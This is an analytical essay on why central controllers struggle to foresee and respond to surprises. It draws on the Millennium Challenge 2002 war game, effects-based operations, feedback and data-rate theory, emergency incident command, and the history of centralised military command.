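Probability cannot account for possibilities nobody has listed, because a probability model divides a total of 100% among a starting set of outcomes and gives anything outside that set zero. Suppose an office building is cold, and the caretaker puts 90% on a cold night, 8% on an open window and 2% on a boiler fault. He turns the heating up, and an hour later the rooms are no warmer. Suppose this happens on 5% of cold nights, half the time when a window is open and always when the boiler is faulty. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching figure gives 4.5, 4 and 2, and rescaling these to a total of 100 gives 43%, 38% and 19%.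 The caretaker has updated correctly, but the real cause is a burst pipe in the cellar, which was not on his list and so still has a probability of zero. Further measurements cannot raise it, because updating only multiplies the existing probability, which is zero.

The operator could reserve a 5% probability for "something else". That is sensible, and might prompt him to go down and look. But he can't work out how likely a given reading would be if the cause were something else, or which valve to turn in that case.

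The list can also include events that nobody has seen, as long as the modeller knows the mechanisms behind them and includes the right ones. For example, a model built on the physics of air and water can produce a storm without precedent. This may be one advantage of the older forecasting systems. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that AI models, which train on about 40 years of weather, do poorly on unprecedented extremes, although they can sometimes learn from similar events in other regions.

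It is hard to anticipate how a society will develop. In 1970 the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with world problems, asked the MIT engineer Jay Forrester to model the global economy. He ran dozens of scenarios. According to *Magical systems thinking* (Works in Progress, 2025), living standards in most of them had begun an irreversible decline by 2025, but world GDP is now about five times its 1970 level. Running more scenarios doesn't help much if they all use the same wrong equations.

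### An opponent who studies the plan

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) recalls Clausewitz's point that each side in a war reacts to the other, so neither can be sure of the effect of its own actions. This difficulty is separate from friction, the small mishaps that would slow an army even if the enemy did nothing.

The best-known modern example is a war game, Millennium Challenge 2002. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes it as the largest joint experiment the United States had conducted, with over 13,500 service members. It was meant to assess "rapid decisive operations", a way of fighting that relied on superior information. General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, put Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, in charge of the enemy side, Red, and announced beforehand that Red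 would have free play and could win.

The American side, Blue, sent an ultimatum whose demands included surrender. Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, explains that he did not wait because he knew roughly when Blue would attack. The United States had announced a policy of pre-emption, Blue's ships were already in the Gulf, and the ultimatum had a deadline. He also knew that Blue could intercept electronic messages, so he sent sensitive ones by courier, and his airfields used flashing lights instead of radio. He struck first, with missiles from land, aircraft and commercial ships, and with speedboats full of explosives. Zenko (2015), who interviewed most of the senior officials involved, reports in *Millennium Challenge* that the attack sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes.

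Blue anticipated at least one important surprise but didn't act on it. Van Riper quotes an assessment dated 15 July, nearly two weeks before the deadline, in which Blue's analysts judged that Red was training to hit a major American target with several kinds of missile almost simultaneously. On 26 July, Van Riper rehearsed over land with about two-thirds of his aircraft and noticed no reaction.

The game's controllers then restored most of the fleet. They counted four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship, and Van Riper says they set that number by working backwards from how many ships Blue needed to continue. They also told Red not to start fights at night, although for a time Blue could. They forbade Red to use chemical weapons, ordered it to expose air defences so that Blue could destroy them, and had it script the surrender of two islands. From 29 July the exercise director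 bypassed Van Riper and gave orders to Red's chief of staff, and Van Riper soon stepped down as commander.

Kernan gave his account at a press briefing that September, published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). The real ships taking part had to stay in sea lanes reserved for training. The computer copied their positions into the simulated Gulf, which put the fleet right off the enemy's coast, when the navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. The controllers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences, which had been firing at civilian traffic. Kernan defended the restart on the grounds that thousands of real troops were waiting to practise a landing and their transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. He denied that anyone had fixed the result in advance.

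His explanation is a good reason to doubt that a real fleet would have sunk in ten minutes. It also supports the restart, since ending a $250 million exercise after a few days would have left almost everything else it was meant to test untested. Restoring the ships therefore doesn't show that the game was rigged.

The rules imposed afterwards are much more damaging. The command conceded in its own final report, which Zenko quotes, that the controllers constrained Red until "the end state was scripted", and that this ensured a Blue victory. Because Blue never got to play on against a free opponent, its victory is no evidence of whether the new way of fighting works against an enemy who adapts. The opening is still informative, because a single commander, working mostly from Blue's announcements and known habits, found an attack that Blue was not ready for. That shows how an opponent can use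 a plan against its makers, but one game can't show how often this would succeed.

### Predicting an enemy's reactions

One of the concepts under test was effects-based operations. It starts sensibly, with planners deciding what change they want in the enemy's behaviour and then choosing actions to bring it about, such as air strikes, sanctions, broadcasts or diplomacy. To choose, they treat the enemy as a system of connected political, military, economic and social systems and look for the links where pressure will have the most effect. They then trace the consequences. For example, cutting the electricity darkens a headquarters and slows its orders, which may persuade its commander to negotiate, but it may also shut down a hospital.

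Each step in the chain is a prediction. If planners get each one right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, a chain of three steps comes out right 51% of the time and a chain of five only 33%. In Van Riper's account, Blue acted to protect transport aircraft from missiles it had already destroyed, and an indirect effect deprived civilians of medical care. This was simulated, and Van Riper had criticized the concept before the game began, but long chains can be expected to produce this kind of failure. Kernan believed in effects-based operations but still concluded that they weren't ready. In his view, they needed systems that could "predict with certainty" what American forces would do, and when and how.

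General James Mattis, who later led the same command, concluded in 2008 that such systems would not arrive. In a memorandum of 14 August, which Small Wars Journal's *Assessment of Effects Based Operations* (2008) reproduces, he wrote that people had misapplied and overextended the concept until it hindered operations. The blog post *The Death of EBO?* (2008) highlights his objection that the concept assumed "an unachievable level of predictability". He ordered the command to stop using the term in its training and doctrine, as Roosevelt reported in Defense Daily. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he later accepted that the approach was sound against closed systems such as a power grid, but held that it had no place in real war.

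Its defenders replied that Mattis had attacked a distorted version of the idea. Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009) argues that the original idea neither required perfect intelligence nor discouraged initiative, and that the problem was how people had applied it. Air force officers similarly defended the effects-based approach in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improvisation Won't Do It*, crediting it with saving lives in the Gulf War. They argued that it could have helped prevent the debacle in Iraq by making planners specify the outcome they wanted and the resources it would take.

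The two sides are partly talking about different things. Working backwards from an aim requires no special ability to predict, and the Iraq example is a fair argument for doing it. Calculating how a whole society will react to a strike does require that ability, and Kernan's remarks show that the command had wanted to make such calculations. The Gulf War is weak evidence that they work, because heavy bombing weakens an army whether or not anybody has predicted the indirect effects correctly. Mattis offered his judgement as a commander, not the results of a test. His exception for power grids helps locate the disagreement, because a grid's wiring can be mapped and does not change in response to an attacker's plan, whereas people may guess the plan and adapt.

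### Preventing trouble or recovering from it

If some disturbances will always come as a surprise, a controller can put less effort into forecasting them and more into recovering from them. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky described this as a choice between anticipation and resilience in *Searching for Safety* (1988). In his usage, anticipation means that a central authority predicts dangers and prevents them before they do harm. Resilience is the capacity to cope with dangers once they have appeared, and to learn from them.

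Wildavsky argued that the choice between anticipation and resilience depends on how predictable the danger is and how much people know about countering it. He recommended anticipation where both are high and resilience where both are low, and in mixed cases he leaned towards resilience with some anticipation. His main worry was that money spent defending against one predicted danger is not available for the danger that actually comes, whereas general resources such as savings, skills and spare equipment help with many different dangers.

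Suppose an office building faces ten possible mishaps, each with a 5% chance of happening in a year. Each costs £10,000 a year to prevent and £60,000 to repair. Preventing all ten costs £100,000 a year, while the expected repair bill is 10 × 0.05 × £60,000, or £30,000, so the owner does better to keep a repair fund. But if the chance of one mishap rises above one in six, its expected repair cost exceeds £10,000 and prevention is cheaper. A good forecast helps the owner identify which mishaps are likely enough to be worth preventing.

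This calculation assumes that the damage can be repaired, and that assumption is the easiest part of Wildavsky's preference for resilience to criticise. A repair fund can't help tenants who have died in a fire, so the owner should install smoke alarms even if fires are rare. Resilience also takes some foresight, because somebody has to buy the spare pumps beforehand, and they won't work in a power cut.

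### Control without a forecast

The strongest objection to the premise is that feedback can control a system without foresight, as a thermostat does. Forrester's early work included keeping an aircraft carrier's radar pointed at the horizon in a heavy Pacific swell. A device that senses each tilt and corrects it quickly enough can do this without predicting the waves.

The objection holds for many problems, and the formula for forecast horizons also shows where it no longer does. If trouble doubles every *T* minutes and the controller takes *τ* minutes to notice and respond, the trouble grows by a factor of 2^(*τ*/*T*) in the meantime. A leak that doubles every ten minutes is eight times as bad after half an hour, which a plumber can probably manage, but about 4,000 times as bad after two hours. The controller has to see ahead only as far as its own delay, so somebody who can change course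 every morning has little use for a perfect forecast of next month.

Delay can also make the correction itself cause errors. Suppose a room is 3 degrees too cold, and every hour the heating or cooling changes its temperature by exactly the error in the last reading. With fresh readings, the room reaches its target after an hour. If the readings are an hour old, the controller keeps heating after the room has reached its target, overshoots by 3 degrees, then cools for too long. The room swings between 3 degrees too cold and 3 degrees too warm indefinitely. Correcting only half the error each time makes the swings die away but slows the response.

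Forrester found the same pattern in a General Electric refrigerator factory in 1956, as Works in Progress recounts. Orders reached the factory through retailers, distributors and a warehouse, each of which added a delay, and small changes in demand became large swings between shortage and glut. His remedies were to smooth production over longer-term sales and to speed up the flow of information. In the classroom version, the Beer Game, small changes in demand can grow by as much as 800% along the supply chain, and players' costs average ten times the optimum. Most of the disturbance comes from people along the chain reacting sensibly to outdated information, and very little comes from customers.

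Feedback therefore works without a forecast when sensing and response are fast compared with the disturbance, and when errors can be undone. Blue's fleet met neither condition, because the attack was over in minutes and ships sunk in a real war can't be restored. According to Zenko, Blue's team learned from its defeat and fended off later attacks, though against an increasingly restricted enemy. The team could learn this way only because the controllers had given it back its ships.

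A coastal town cannot wait to evacuate until its wind gauges register a hurricane, because too little time would remain to get everyone out. It needs a few days' warning, which is well within the forecast horizon. For that decision, an AI model's tendency to underestimate the strongest storms matters much more than whether month-ahead forecasts will ever be possible.

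## What the centre can know in time

Feedback can replace foresight only if the controller learns of a disturbance in time to act on it. The best-known argument that a centre cannot get enough of this information comes from economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that an economy depends on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" just as much as on scientific knowledge, which he conceded a well-chosen panel of experts might command best. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is standing idle. Nobody has all of this knowledge, so Hayek concluded that a planner has to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

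He gave two reasons why people cannot simply send what they know to the planner. Circumstances change daily, and a factory keeps running only because somebody finds another supplier at once when the usual one fails to deliver. Planners also work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

Hayek also saw that the man on the spot knows too little about the rest of the economy. Prices supply much of what he lacks. If a source of tin is lost, the price rises, and thousands of users economise on tin without needing to know what happened. Armies and fire brigades have no such price, so someone has to inform their local decision-makers about the wider situation.

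Three different obstacles can keep knowledge from reaching the centre in time, and Hayek discussed only two of them. Some knowledge takes a lot of work to send, such as the setting of every radiator valve in a thousand buildings. Some is soon out of date, such as the news that a pipe burst two minutes ago. And some people know things they cannot put into words, like a caretaker who can hear that the boiler sounds wrong but cannot explain how.

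### How many bits a controller needs

Control theorists have calculated the least information a distant controller can manage with, for systems in which any deviation grows by a fixed factor at each step unless someone counters it. The result, called the data-rate theorem, appears in Nair, Evans and colleagues, in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*. If *R* is the average number of bits per step that the sensor can send, a controller can stabilise the system only if

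*R* > Σ log₂ |*η*|

where the sum runs over the growth factors *η* of size 1 or more. Smaller factors don't count, because those deviations die away by themselves.

Suppose a chemical plant has two temperatures, and deviations double every minute in one and triple in the other. The controller knows only that the two deviations lie somewhere within a certain rectangle. A minute later the rectangle is twice as wide and three times as tall, so its area is six times as large. The controller's orders can shift the rectangle, but only messages can shrink it, by narrowing down which part of it the plant is in. The messages therefore have to divide the area by more than six per minute on average, which takes more than log₂ 2 + log₂ 3 = log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits per minute.

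With 2 bits a minute, each message can identify one of four parts of the rectangle, so the area of uncertainty still grows by half every minute, however clever the controller is. Three bits a minute are enough to shrink the area. Over two minutes the rectangle becomes four times as wide and nine times as tall, but two 3-bit messages have 64 possible combinations. Dividing the width into 5 and the height into 12 uses 60 of them and leaves a rectangle 80% as wide and 75% as tall as the original.

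Random disturbances barely change these numbers. In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved that for a system with one growth factor *a*, the sensor needs ⌊*a*⌋ + 1 different messages to choose from at each step. If *a* is below 2, as it is in many real systems, one bit per step is enough. The bit usually gives the sign of the deviation, but every so often it shows whether the deviation is still within the expected range. If a large shock has pushed it out, the controller stops issuing corrections and considers wider and wider ranges until it has located the system again.

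Stabilising a system in this sense only prevents its deviations from growing without limit, which is a much weaker guarantee than keeping them within a tolerance. If no single disturbance exceeds *B*, the best guarantee with one bit per step is a deviation of at most *B*/(1 − *a*/2). For disturbances of up to 1 degree, that is 4 degrees when the growth factor *a* is 1.5 and 20 degrees when it is 1.9. Sending 4 bits per step would reduce the 4 degrees to about 1.1. But no number of bits can guarantee less than 1 degree, because another disturbance can always occur after the latest message.

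Delay makes each message less useful. Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues (2016), in *The value of timing information in event-triggered control*, consider a sensor that sends a message only when the error in the controller's estimate reaches an agreed size. If the message arrives instantly, its timing reveals the size of the error and one bit can add the direction, so the sensor needs fewer bits than the theorem seems to require. This advantage shrinks as the delay grows, and disappears once the delay equals the time the error takes to double. With longer delays, the sensor has to send more than the theorem's minimum because its reports are too old when they arrive. Organisations do something similar when they ask subordinates to report only exceptions. But no messages are lost in the model, whereas a platoon may be silent because its radio is broken.

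These requirements are tiny by modern standards. A thousand separate problems, each doubling every minute, would require slightly more than 1,000 bits a minute, which even an early telephone modem could send in a few seconds. The theorem therefore gives little support to the premise that a centre knows too little, at least where the only difficulty is the amount of data. But it assumes that the sensor measures everything relevant, that the controller knows how the system behaves, and that the two have agreed on a code. If that code has no signal for a burst pipe, extra bandwidth won't let the sensor report one.

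The theorem also has a narrower scope for nonlinear systems, in which effects are not proportional to causes. Nair and colleagues extend it to these systems only near the desired state. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) emphasises that bringing such a system back from far away is a fundamentally different problem.

### Late reports and slow responses

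Even when a controller has perfect reports, the situation can get worse before its orders take effect. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer studied this with a simulated forest fire. *Achieving what cannot be done*, by Brehmer and Nählinder, describes a version in which a student plays a fire chief who sees a map of 324 squares and commands eight fire-fighting units. A spotter plane reports every fire accurately and at once. The units move one square per time step, and the fire spreads while they travel, so a distant fire needs more units than it seems to need when the chief gives the order.

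In the first experiment, ten students each fought 28 fires. One unit was enough for a close fire, while a distant one needed four. The students sent an average of 3.2 units to the close fires and 4.2 to the distant ones. They lost one square to each close fire, which was the minimum, but an average of 5.7 to each distant fire, where they could have lost only four with the right orders from the starting position. They had also moved nearly all their units away from the base before the fires began, to be nearer wherever one might break out.

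In the second experiment, Brehmer and Nählinder banned such moves. The 40 students each fought 20 fires or pairs of fires. They now sent no more units to distant fires than to close ones in the first time step, and the fire reached the base in 11% of runs, compared with 0.7% in the first experiment. Average losses in the final quarter were 38 squares, against about 2 in the first. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers counted a lost base as the loss of all 324 squares in the second experiment but left such runs out of the average in the first. They also ran the second experiment twice as fast and asked students to keep costs down. The rate of lost bases is better evidence, though these changes may partly explain the increase.

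The most successful students were no better than the others at judging how many units a fire needed, but they sent more units immediately. Spreading the units out beforehand also worked without a precise forecast, much as a city places its fire stations without knowing which house will burn.

Travel time would also slow a local commander whose units were far away, so these experiments do not show that a centre is at a disadvantage. Late reports are a bigger problem for a centre than for a local commander. Brehmer and Nählinder summarise earlier experiments in which people learned to cope with travel time but had considerable trouble with late reports and with a lag before their orders took effect. They suggest that people can see a fire engine travelling across the map but have to infer that a report is old. A commander who does not realise that a report is old may respond to a fire that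 has already moved on.

### Too many decisions

A headquarters can also receive everything promptly and still fall behind. Hubbard, Kott and Martin (2016), in *Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams*, model a headquarters that makes more mistakes as it has to decide faster. Mistakes cause trouble in the field, which leads to more requests for decisions. Let *u* be the number of orders per hour that arrive from above, *x* the total number of decisions the headquarters has to make, *e*(*x*) the share it gets wrong, and *K* the number of new requests that each wrong decision causes. If the workload settles down, it satisfies

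*x* = *u* + *K* × *e*(*x*) × *x*

Suppose a headquarters receives ten requests an hour and each mistake causes two more. If it gets 10% of its decisions wrong, it must make 12.5 decisions an hour. If the extra work raises the error rate to 30%, the workload rises towards 25 an hour. At an error rate of 50%, each decision creates one new request on average, so the backlog grows without limit. If each mistake caused only half a request on average, the workload would level off at no more than 20 an hour, even if every decision were wrong.

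Overload spreads in the larger version of the model, which has several levels of command. A struggling unit asks its superior for clarification more often, the superior makes more mistakes, and these mistakes burden its other subordinates. As orders from the top increase, the error rate stays nearly constant for a while and then rises steeply. An organisation close to collapse can therefore have a good recent record. When Hubbard and colleagues added a component that moved work away from struggling units, the organisation collapsed at a higher workload.

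They also recommend that superiors ignore less important requests and use command by negation, in which a subordinate goes ahead unless the superior objects. If an overloaded headquarters overlooks a request, the subordinate still acts instead of being left waiting, as happens under command by permission. However, the headquarters may then fail to stop a bad plan.

The model is a reason to look for this kind of collapse, but Hubbard and colleagues didn't fit it to data from any real organisation. They acknowledge that there is little firm evidence on how time pressure affects decisions by whole teams. The case for delegation also rests partly on the assumption that more independent subordinates send fewer requests upwards. In the simple version, the field carries out every correct order successfully and never becomes overloaded, whereas an overloaded local commander would also start making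 mistakes.

### The first hours of an emergency

Large emergencies combine late reports, slow responses and overload. Many countries manage them with an incident command system, a standard hierarchy in which commanders at the scene answer to people who coordinate the police, fire and medical services. In *A Critical Examination of the Assumptions Regarding Centralized Coordination*, Groenendaal, Helsloot and Scholtens (2013) challenge two assumptions behind such systems, that somebody above the front line has to coordinate its work and that commanders can steer the front line at all in the first few hours.

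The evidence against the second assumption is fairly good. After a railway accident at Ais Gill in England in 1995, the first commanders discussed three ways of getting casualties to hospital and chose one, but responders pursued all three. After the Oklahoma City bombing, also in 1995, some police officers left their posts on the perimeter to join the rescue.

Groenendaal and colleagues explain this partly through research by Gary Klein and others on experienced fire commanders. Under time pressure, the commanders seldom compared options. They recognised a familiar pattern and did the first thing that came to mind, which usually worked. This is close to knowledge that people cannot put into words, since a commander may be unable to list the cues quickly enough for a superior to check the decision. Relying on recognition also makes ingrained habits hard to override. In a 1994 wildfire near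 Storm King Mountain in Colorado, retreating firefighters kept their heavy tools and died, although colleagues had shouted at them to drop the tools and hurry.

It is harder to show that the front line does well without coordination. Researchers who observed Swedish emergency exercises found that the services worked largely in parallel and depended little on each other, so closer collaboration would have brought few benefits. But an exercise may leave out the conflicts that a real disaster creates. Senior commanders of the Amsterdam fire service said they had little control in the first hours, but they could not give a first-hand example of this causing problems. One of the three researchers on that study was also a commander there. The commanders' admission that they lacked control is credible because it does not flatter them. Their impression that it did no harm is much weaker evidence,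 because people who cannot see what the front line is doing may also miss its mistakes.

As an alternative, Groenendaal and colleagues propose simple rules that let responders coordinate through marks they leave for one another. After a fireworks explosion wrecked a Dutch neighbourhood, rescuers put a coloured sign on the door of each building they had searched. Other rescuers got up-to-date information at the building itself and went on to the next one, so nobody had to keep a central list.

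Such rules fail when the important fact is out of sight. At a fire in the Dutch village of De Punt in 2008, teams unaware of each other attacked the building from opposite sides, which can drive the flames towards one of them. At the Eschede train crash in Germany in 1998, an incident commander on a hill saw two separate areas of wreckage, while arriving crews all stopped at the first. His radio link did not work, so he had a fire engine block the main road, and the detour led later crews to the second area. Nobody below could have seen the need for this. He controlled where the rescue work took place without directing any of it himself.

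Groenendaal and colleagues cite defenders of incident command systems, who argue that responders need someone to allocate scarce resources and settle conflicts. Leonard and Howitt judged the system useful, flexible and robust in many situations, and preferred practising it to replacing it. Moynihan saw practitioners' continued choice of the system as a sign of benefits that its critics overlook. Boin and 't Hart thought good communication mattered more than formal structure, but still found the system suitable. Groenendaal and colleagues reply that most of the supporting studies concern brushfires or look only at command posts, without checking what changed at the front.

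Neither side has compared similar emergencies with and without central coordination. Groenendaal and colleagues also limit their case to the first, life-saving phase and accept that incident command may work well afterwards, which narrows the disagreement. By then reports are up to date and citywide shortages matter more.

### What a short report leaves out

A centre usually receives only summaries of what its subordinates know, and a summary can be accurate but nearly useless for the decision at hand. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) analyses this problem for teams of AI agents, although the mathematics would apply equally to human staff. In the paper's model, specialists each read a local record and send a short report to a coordinator, who can then go back to the records with extra effort.

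In one case, a service centre has to fill twelve appointments but has capacity for only eleven, so it needs one outside provider. Each appointment has its own record of compatible providers. A specialist could use one bit to report either whether a particular provider is available or whether any provider is. If the particular provider is available, the coordinator can use it immediately, but if not, the coordinator still has to search. If the specialist instead reports that some provider is available, the coordinator has exactly one record to read.

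The difference can be very large. Suppose there are 100 tasks and a shortage of one provider. Each task has a 10% chance of having a provider of its own, who is equally likely to be any of 100 people. Narrow reports give the coordinator the best chance of finishing without reading anything. But by Ao and colleagues' formula, it will then need about nine further readings on average, and 100 in the worst case. With broad reports, it never needs more than one.

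Reports can also be good individually but combine poorly. Suppose two providers each have one free slot, numbered 00 to 99, and the coordinator wants to know whether it is the same slot. Each provider reports one digit, which narrows its slot to ten possibilities. If both report the first digit and both send a 4, ten slots could still match, and the coordinator may need ten checks. If one reports the first digit and the other the second, only one slot could match, and two checks settle it. This advantage is smaller on average if matches are rare, because two different first digits rule out a match immediately.

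A good summary is especially hard to write before anyone knows what the centre will ask. In another of the paper's examples, a 10-bit report can either list which of ten regular resources are available or give the location of a single backup among 1,024 places. If most requests concern the regular resources, the list answers more of them immediately, but finding the backup may take 1,023 checks. If the report gave the backup's location instead, no request would need more than one check. Someone who judged the reports by how often they gave an immediate answer would choose the list and notice the problem only in an emergency.

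Ao and colleagues also tested whether reviewing a plan improves it. An AI planner that worked only from reports got five of eight service plans right. A reviewer with the same reports also got five right, while one that could return to the records got all eight right after an average of 2.25 extra readings. The sample is tiny, but the calculations behind it show that the first planner had already made the best possible use of its reports, so further thought could not help. A headquarters in this position needs a way to ask questions, because more analysts studying the same summaries won't improve its decisions.

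The model assumes that reports are accurate and that the records do not change during planning, so it leaves out people's motives and knowledge that expires. Abbott, in *Complex Systems + Systems Engineering = Complex Systems Engineering*, points out that when a central authority decides by clear rules, people learn to phrase their requests to get the answer they want. The centre then learns less from each request, however quickly it arrives.

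### Whether sensors, networks and AI remove the bottleneck

Faster communications do not necessarily remove these limits. After Hurricane Katrina hit the United States in 2005, many people expected modern networks to let the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) direct the relief effort as a single chain of command. *Decision Making in Very Large Networks*, an opinion column published soon afterwards in Communications of the ACM, cites Hayek and rejects this idea. It argues that a central director would receive more data than anyone could process, that the unprocessed data would go out of date, and that a flood of data from the centre would overwhelm everyone else too.

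The relief effort went badly, but that is weak evidence for the column's diagnosis. The storm had destroyed local communications, and many agencies did not accept a common authority, which would have caused trouble even if FEMA had known everything. The column's alternative, a market board where people post offers and requests for help, was untested in such relief networks. The point about too much data is also much weaker now that an AI system can read every message as it arrives.

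The reply succeeds almost completely for knowledge that is only hard to send. Hayek's planner needed statistics because no office could handle a separate entry for every machine and crate. A modern database can, so planners no longer have to lump different things together. But the database still contains only what somebody decided to record or a sensor happened to detect.

When knowledge expires quickly, better technology lets a centre keep up with faster problems than before, but not with the fastest. Drone video in Ukraine, for example, can show a distant commander the front as it is now, and software can shorten the time between seeing something and deciding what to do. But people and vehicles still take time to move, and a broken link can delay a report just when it matters most.

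Technology can also capture some of the knowledge that people cannot put into words. A camera can transmit a scene that nobody at the site could describe, and a model trained on enough examples may learn to recognise a dangerous fire much as an experienced officer does. But the model can't learn from cues that no sensor picks up, such as a floor that feels soft underfoot, and it has few examples of rare situations to learn from. In theory, a centre that received and could process all the local information would never have to do worse than its parts, because it could copy their decisions. Real centres fall short of this partly because they lack some of these cues and examples.

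An AI system at the centre can also relieve an overloaded headquarters, but only if people let it act without approving each decision, because otherwise it can work no faster than they can read. They may then be unable to supervise it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that people struggle to monitor and override agents that work at superhuman speed and scale, and that an emergency stop or a rollback may not help if an action is irreversible. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that a person in the loop has no meaningful control if they see the wrong evidence or arrive after the change has happened. The software may then detect a disturbance in time while the people responsible find out too late.

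## Centralised command in war

Armies have long experience of directing large numbers of people from a distance while an enemy tries to stop them. If gaps in a centre's control cause serious failures (premise 4), battles should provide plenty of examples. They do, but a defeated army usually had several problems at once, so it is hard to tell how much its command system contributed to the defeat.

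### Friction and the first battle

Clausewitz wrote in *On War* that "everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." He used the word "friction" for the small difficulties that add up until an army falls short of its plan. He compared the army to a traveller who expects to finish the last two stages of his journey by evening, but finds no fresh horses, then hills and bad roads, and is glad to reach a miserable inn in the dark. In an army, fog can keep a report from reaching the general, rain can make a three-hour march take eight, and the least important man in a battalion can delay it.

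Suppose an attack depends on 50 details, such as a guide turning up or a bridge holding, and each goes right 99% of the time. If the details are independent, everything goes right in about 61% of attacks, or about 5% if there are 300 details. In practice, mishaps tend to happen together, since one wet night delays every column. This makes both perfect and disastrous days more likely than they would be if the details were independent.

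Clausewitz wanted generals to know about friction so that they would overcome it where possible and stop expecting a precision that it rules out. Friction is a better reason to keep reserves and allow spare time than to delegate decisions, because a captain's messenger can get lost as easily as a general's.

The saying that no plan survives contact with the enemy paraphrases Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff from 1857 to 1888. In *On Strategy* (1871), Moltke made the narrower claim that no plan extends "with any certainty" beyond the first contact with the enemy's main force, because victory or defeat changes the situation too much for anyone to see past it. His claim concerns how far ahead a plan can reach, much like a forecast horizon. Moltke's staff planned the railway journeys to the frontier in great detail, since the enemy could do little to disturb them. Once the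 fighting began, he relied much more on general directives. Rosseels (2012), in *Moltke's Mission Command Philosophy in the Twenty-First Century*, credits him as the first military leader to see that one commander could no longer direct everything from a central position.

### More information, or less need for it

In *Command in War*, van Creveld writes that commanders seek certainty about three things: the enemy, surroundings such as weather and terrain, and their own forces. How much certainty they need depends on the task. A headquarters with less information than its task requires can process more, using a larger staff and faster communications, or it can redesign the force, or even the task, so that it needs less.

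A headquarters commanding ten battalions whose movements all depend on each other has 45 pairs to coordinate. If it splits them into two groups of five, each with its own guns and supplies, each group commander coordinates ten pairs and the headquarters only has to coordinate the two groups. The split causes some waste, because one group's guns may stand idle while the other group runs short.

Van Creveld concludes that progress in command has usually come from finding ways around the limits of existing technology, and less often from more advanced technology. He recommends letting people decide at the lowest practical level and giving their units what they need to act alone. He still wants headquarters to play an active part. Reports should flow in both directions, and commanders should send trusted officers to find out what the routine reports leave out, a practice he calls the "directed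 telescope".

The British attack on the Somme in France, on 1 July 1916, is his example of a command that tried to eliminate uncertainty through planning. After a week of shelling, the artillery was to move from one line of targets to the next at fixed times, and the infantry was to follow. Telephone cables ran as far as the British front trench. Beyond it, messages depended largely on runners crossing open ground under fire, so headquarters lost touch with the attack almost as soon as it began.

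In *Command or Control*, Bungay (2015) describes the morning at X Corps. Its commander, Morland, watched from Engelbelmer, five kilometres west of the German-held village of Thiepval. The attack started at 7:30. At about 8:30 Morland learned that one brigade had taken a strongpoint called the Schwaben Redoubt, but that his other attacking brigades and the neighbouring corps were struggling. At 8:32 that brigade's division asked whether its reserve brigade should still advance through the redoubt to the second German line, as planned. Morland decided to wait for more information. Thirteen minutes later, another division's reserve brigade moved to support an attack that had already failed.

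Waiting would have been sensible if the fighting had paused, but the brigade was still following its timetable, and the corps's order to hold it back came too late. The men got close to the second line while their own artillery was still shelling it. By night the division had lost most of the ground it had gained.

The British lost 57,000 men on the first day of the Somme, killed, wounded, missing or captured. Western Front Association's *The True Texture of the Somme* calls the day a freak, since it accounted for an eighth of the losses in a battle that lasted another 141 days. The command system explains only some of the first day's losses. The shelling had left much of the barbed wire and many machine guns intact, and a great many men fell within minutes of leaving their trenches. Further south, divisions under the same army headquarters, with the same kind of timetable, took the village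 of Montauban that day. The case against centralised command is stronger for the hours after the initial attack, when the officers who could move the reserves did not know where those troops would help.

The Germans also had to change how they commanded. According to Defence-in-Depth's *The Battle of the Somme and German Battle Management* (2016), their leaders at first welcomed the offensive, expecting to defeat it quickly. As the battle grew, supplying the front with men, ammunition and materials became one of its greatest challenges and required new methods. This was partly a job for central command, because a captain in a trench knows how many shells he needs but cannot decide how to divide the supply along the whole front.

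In Vietnam, half a century later, American commanders had plenty of radios, and helicopters to fly over the fighting. In van Creveld's account, a company commander in a firefight might have his battalion commander circling overhead, the brigade commander above him and the division commander higher still. Each could call down and ask for an explanation. If four superiors each wanted a two-minute report every 20 minutes, the captain would spend 40% of the battle talking to them. The war also had few front lines to measure progress by, so headquarters collected statistics such as counts of enemy dead, which gave units a reason to exaggerate. Van Creveld argues that the system for reducing uncertainty had itself created a large demand for information.

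Centralised command drew similar complaints in later wars. Roman (1997) argues in *The Command or Control Dilemma* that centralised control made the US Air Force slow to respond to events on the battlefield. In the 1991 Gulf War, the air tasking order, which assigned aircraft their missions, ran to 5,000 pages and took three days to plan and carry out. General Merrill McPeak complained that "we have hitched our jets to a hot air balloon". According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command*, layers of people and technology in Iraq and Afghanistan created an endless demand for information, which turned headquarters' attention inward, away from the enemy.

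These facts don't show that centralisation caused the American defeat in Vietnam, where the United States also faced an elusive enemy and had a weak ally. The 1991 air campaign was a great success despite its slow planning. A three-day planning cycle matters little when the target is a bridge, but a lot when it is a truck that can move before the strike.

### Network-centric warfare

The 1991 victory reduced interest in such problems. Van Creveld (2004) recalled in *Moshe Dayan, Vietnam, & Iraq* that military history then went out of fashion in the American forces, because people who had done so well saw little point in studying their predecessors' mistakes. Some planners expected technology to remove the uncertainty. In 1996, Admiral William Owens described a "system of systems" that would give commanders a better view of the battle and help them assign weapons to targets quickly. Two years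 later, Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka brought the term network-centric warfare into public use.

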